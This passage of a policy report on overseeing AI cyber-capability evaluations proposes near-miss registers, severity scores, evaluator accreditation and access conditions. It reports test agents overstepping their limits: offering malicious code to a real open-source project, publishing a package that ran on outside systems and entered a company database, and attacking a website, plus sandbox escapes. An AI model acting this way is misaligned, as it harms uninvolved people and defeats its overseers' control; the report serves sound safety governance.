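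A certificate could also make things worse if people relied on it after the environment changed. It should apply to one version of the configuration and expire when anyone changes the network, the tools or the model. Renewing it could slow a team that changes its environment daily, although software could repeat most of the connection tests automatically.

### Severity scores and a register of near-misses

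The Key Practices recommend severity scoring, and participants in NIST's workshop wanted consistent terms for classifying incidents. A single severity score would have to combine the harm that occurred with how close the agent came to causing more. It may be better to report the two separately, though this is again this report's own suggestion.

| Event | Effect on outsiders | What prevented worse |
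|---|---|---|
| A gateway blocks an agent's request to a forbidden site | None | A technical barrier and any later ones |
| AISI's agent offers malicious code to a real project | Volunteers' time, attempted deception | The maintainer's refusal |
| Mythos 5 publishes its package on PyPI | Code ran on 15 real systems, one company's database entered | Very little |

The first two events did no lasting damage, but in the second, that outcome depended on the judgement of a volunteer who had never agreed to take part. A score based only on harm would be almost the same for both. Evaluators would also have a reason to be lenient when grading their own mistakes, so an outsider should review at least a sample.

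Scores would also make a shared register of near-misses manageable when there are too many to learn much from reading them one at a time. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents exceeded acceptable bounds.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a common international record of incidents. Each entry would describe the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, how anyone noticed, who was affected, and the conditions for restarting. Entries would separate observed behaviour from theories about the agent's intent, which seems especially wise because Mythos 5's stated beliefs explained its actions poorly. Evaluators would publish a summary and give the sensitive details only to regulators and affected organisations. The OECD, a group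 of mostly wealthy countries, already collects AI incidents and hazards, but it relies on news reports, which rarely cover a near-miss in a private test.

Pooling reports helps because dangerous faults may be rare. Suppose ten evaluators use similar software, and a fault in it lets an agent escape once in 2,000 runs. An evaluator that does 1,000 runs a year has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing the fault in that time. The chance that at least one of the ten sees it is over 99 per cent, but without a register, the others may have to discover it themselves. The entries should include the number of runs, because a long list of near-misses could come from a dangerous lab or from a busy one that reports honestly.

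Britain may make some of this reporting compulsory. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that ministers intend to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near-misses. It is not yet clear which organisations the rules would cover or what would count as "frontier" AI. If the rules cover only operators of essential services, they would leave out most evaluators.

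Evaluators may be reluctant to report incidents if a victim or a prosecutor could use the reports against them. US aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s through a confidential reporting scheme, run by NASA, that shields people who report unintentional errors from some penalties. A similar scheme for evaluators would encourage honest reports, but it shouldn't keep incidents secret from the people whose systems the agent entered, because they need to know what happened.

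### Accrediting evaluators without driving them out

Laboratories in many other fields can already get independent accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for competence. Extending accreditation to cyber evaluators is this report's inference, though the Federation of American Scientists' plan for independent assessors is broadly similar. An accreditor could check whether a team can isolate a network, analyse small samples properly and manage conflicts of interest.

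Accreditation wouldn't guarantee safety. AISI and Irregular were among the most experienced evaluators, and both would probably have passed a general test of competence in June 2026. The failures were in a particular judgement or configuration, so accreditation would have to come with checks on individual tests.

Cost could be a bigger problem. If accreditation cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), it would take 2 per cent of a $10 million budget and 40 per cent of a $500,000 one. University groups and small non-profits might give up, leaving developers to choose from a few large contractors that depend on their business. Eurasia Review raises the same objection to expensive reporting rules and suggests shared facilities and common templates. AISI has already released some of its tools for anyone to use, including one for running agents in sandboxes.

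The largest companies might also shape the rules in their own favour. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that frontier developers could agree on safety standards. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging". He was talking about developers' power over their rivals, but the argument applies at least as strongly to their power over evaluators, because developers shouldn't control who qualifies to criticise them.

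The sensible compromise is to require accreditation only for the most dangerous tests, such as giving tools to a strong model with its safeguards removed. A researcher who studies published transcripts or tests a weak model on a laptop shouldn't need accreditation.

### How much access evaluators need, and what they owe in return

An evaluator's access to new models can depend on politics. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Later in September, according to Politico's sources, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this policy applied to every new frontier model. None of these accounts gives AISI's July incident as the reason.

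By 12 October, AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI's access still depends on voluntary agreements. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

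Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access so that they can verify developers' safety measures. This would let them see problems during training and ask follow-up questions, whereas METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and a set of dates the company chose. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may start to see things its way. Rotating them regularly and giving them the right to publish without the company's approval would help.

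Fladgate reports that Elon Musk suggested competing developers test each other's models. They have the skills and computers to do so, but they could profit from a rival's bad result and might learn its trade secrets. NIST's draft recommends red teams without conflicting incentives.

The draft also recommends giving a red team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and considering every level of access from the public interface to the model's code and parameters. It suggests protecting testers from legal action and giving vetted researchers versions with fewer safeguards. These recommendations are a good starting point, though not every test needs the highest level of access. An evaluator can use the public version to estimate what an ordinary criminal can do with a closed model, but needs the cyber classifiers off, a large token budget and a version that doesn't change during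 the test to estimate the most the model can do. Access to the parameters matters most if the developer plans to release them or if a thief might get them.

The EU code already expects something from outside evaluators in return. They must have suitable information security and protect the developer's confidential information. These conditions protect the company. After 2026, evaluators also owe protection to people who have nothing to do with the test. This report would match the conditions to the access:

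| Access | Security in return |
|---|---|
| Public version, no tools | The ordinary terms of use, with protection for good-faith research |
| Public version, with tools | A fixed scope and limits on internet access |
| Safeguards off, with tools | Proof of isolation, live monitoring and a duty to search old runs after a fault |
| The model's parameters | All of the above, plus strong protection against theft |

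The second row matters because the agents that attacked Epoch AI's website in October had the public interface's protections switched on.

Developers should meet the same conditions when they run the tests themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own evaluations also reached outsiders, so there is no reason to assume a test is safer because it happens inside the company. A developer that refuses access on security grounds should have to name the condition the evaluator failed to meet. The evaluator could then fix the problem and reapply, and the developer would find it harder to use security as an excuse to avoid an unwelcome result.
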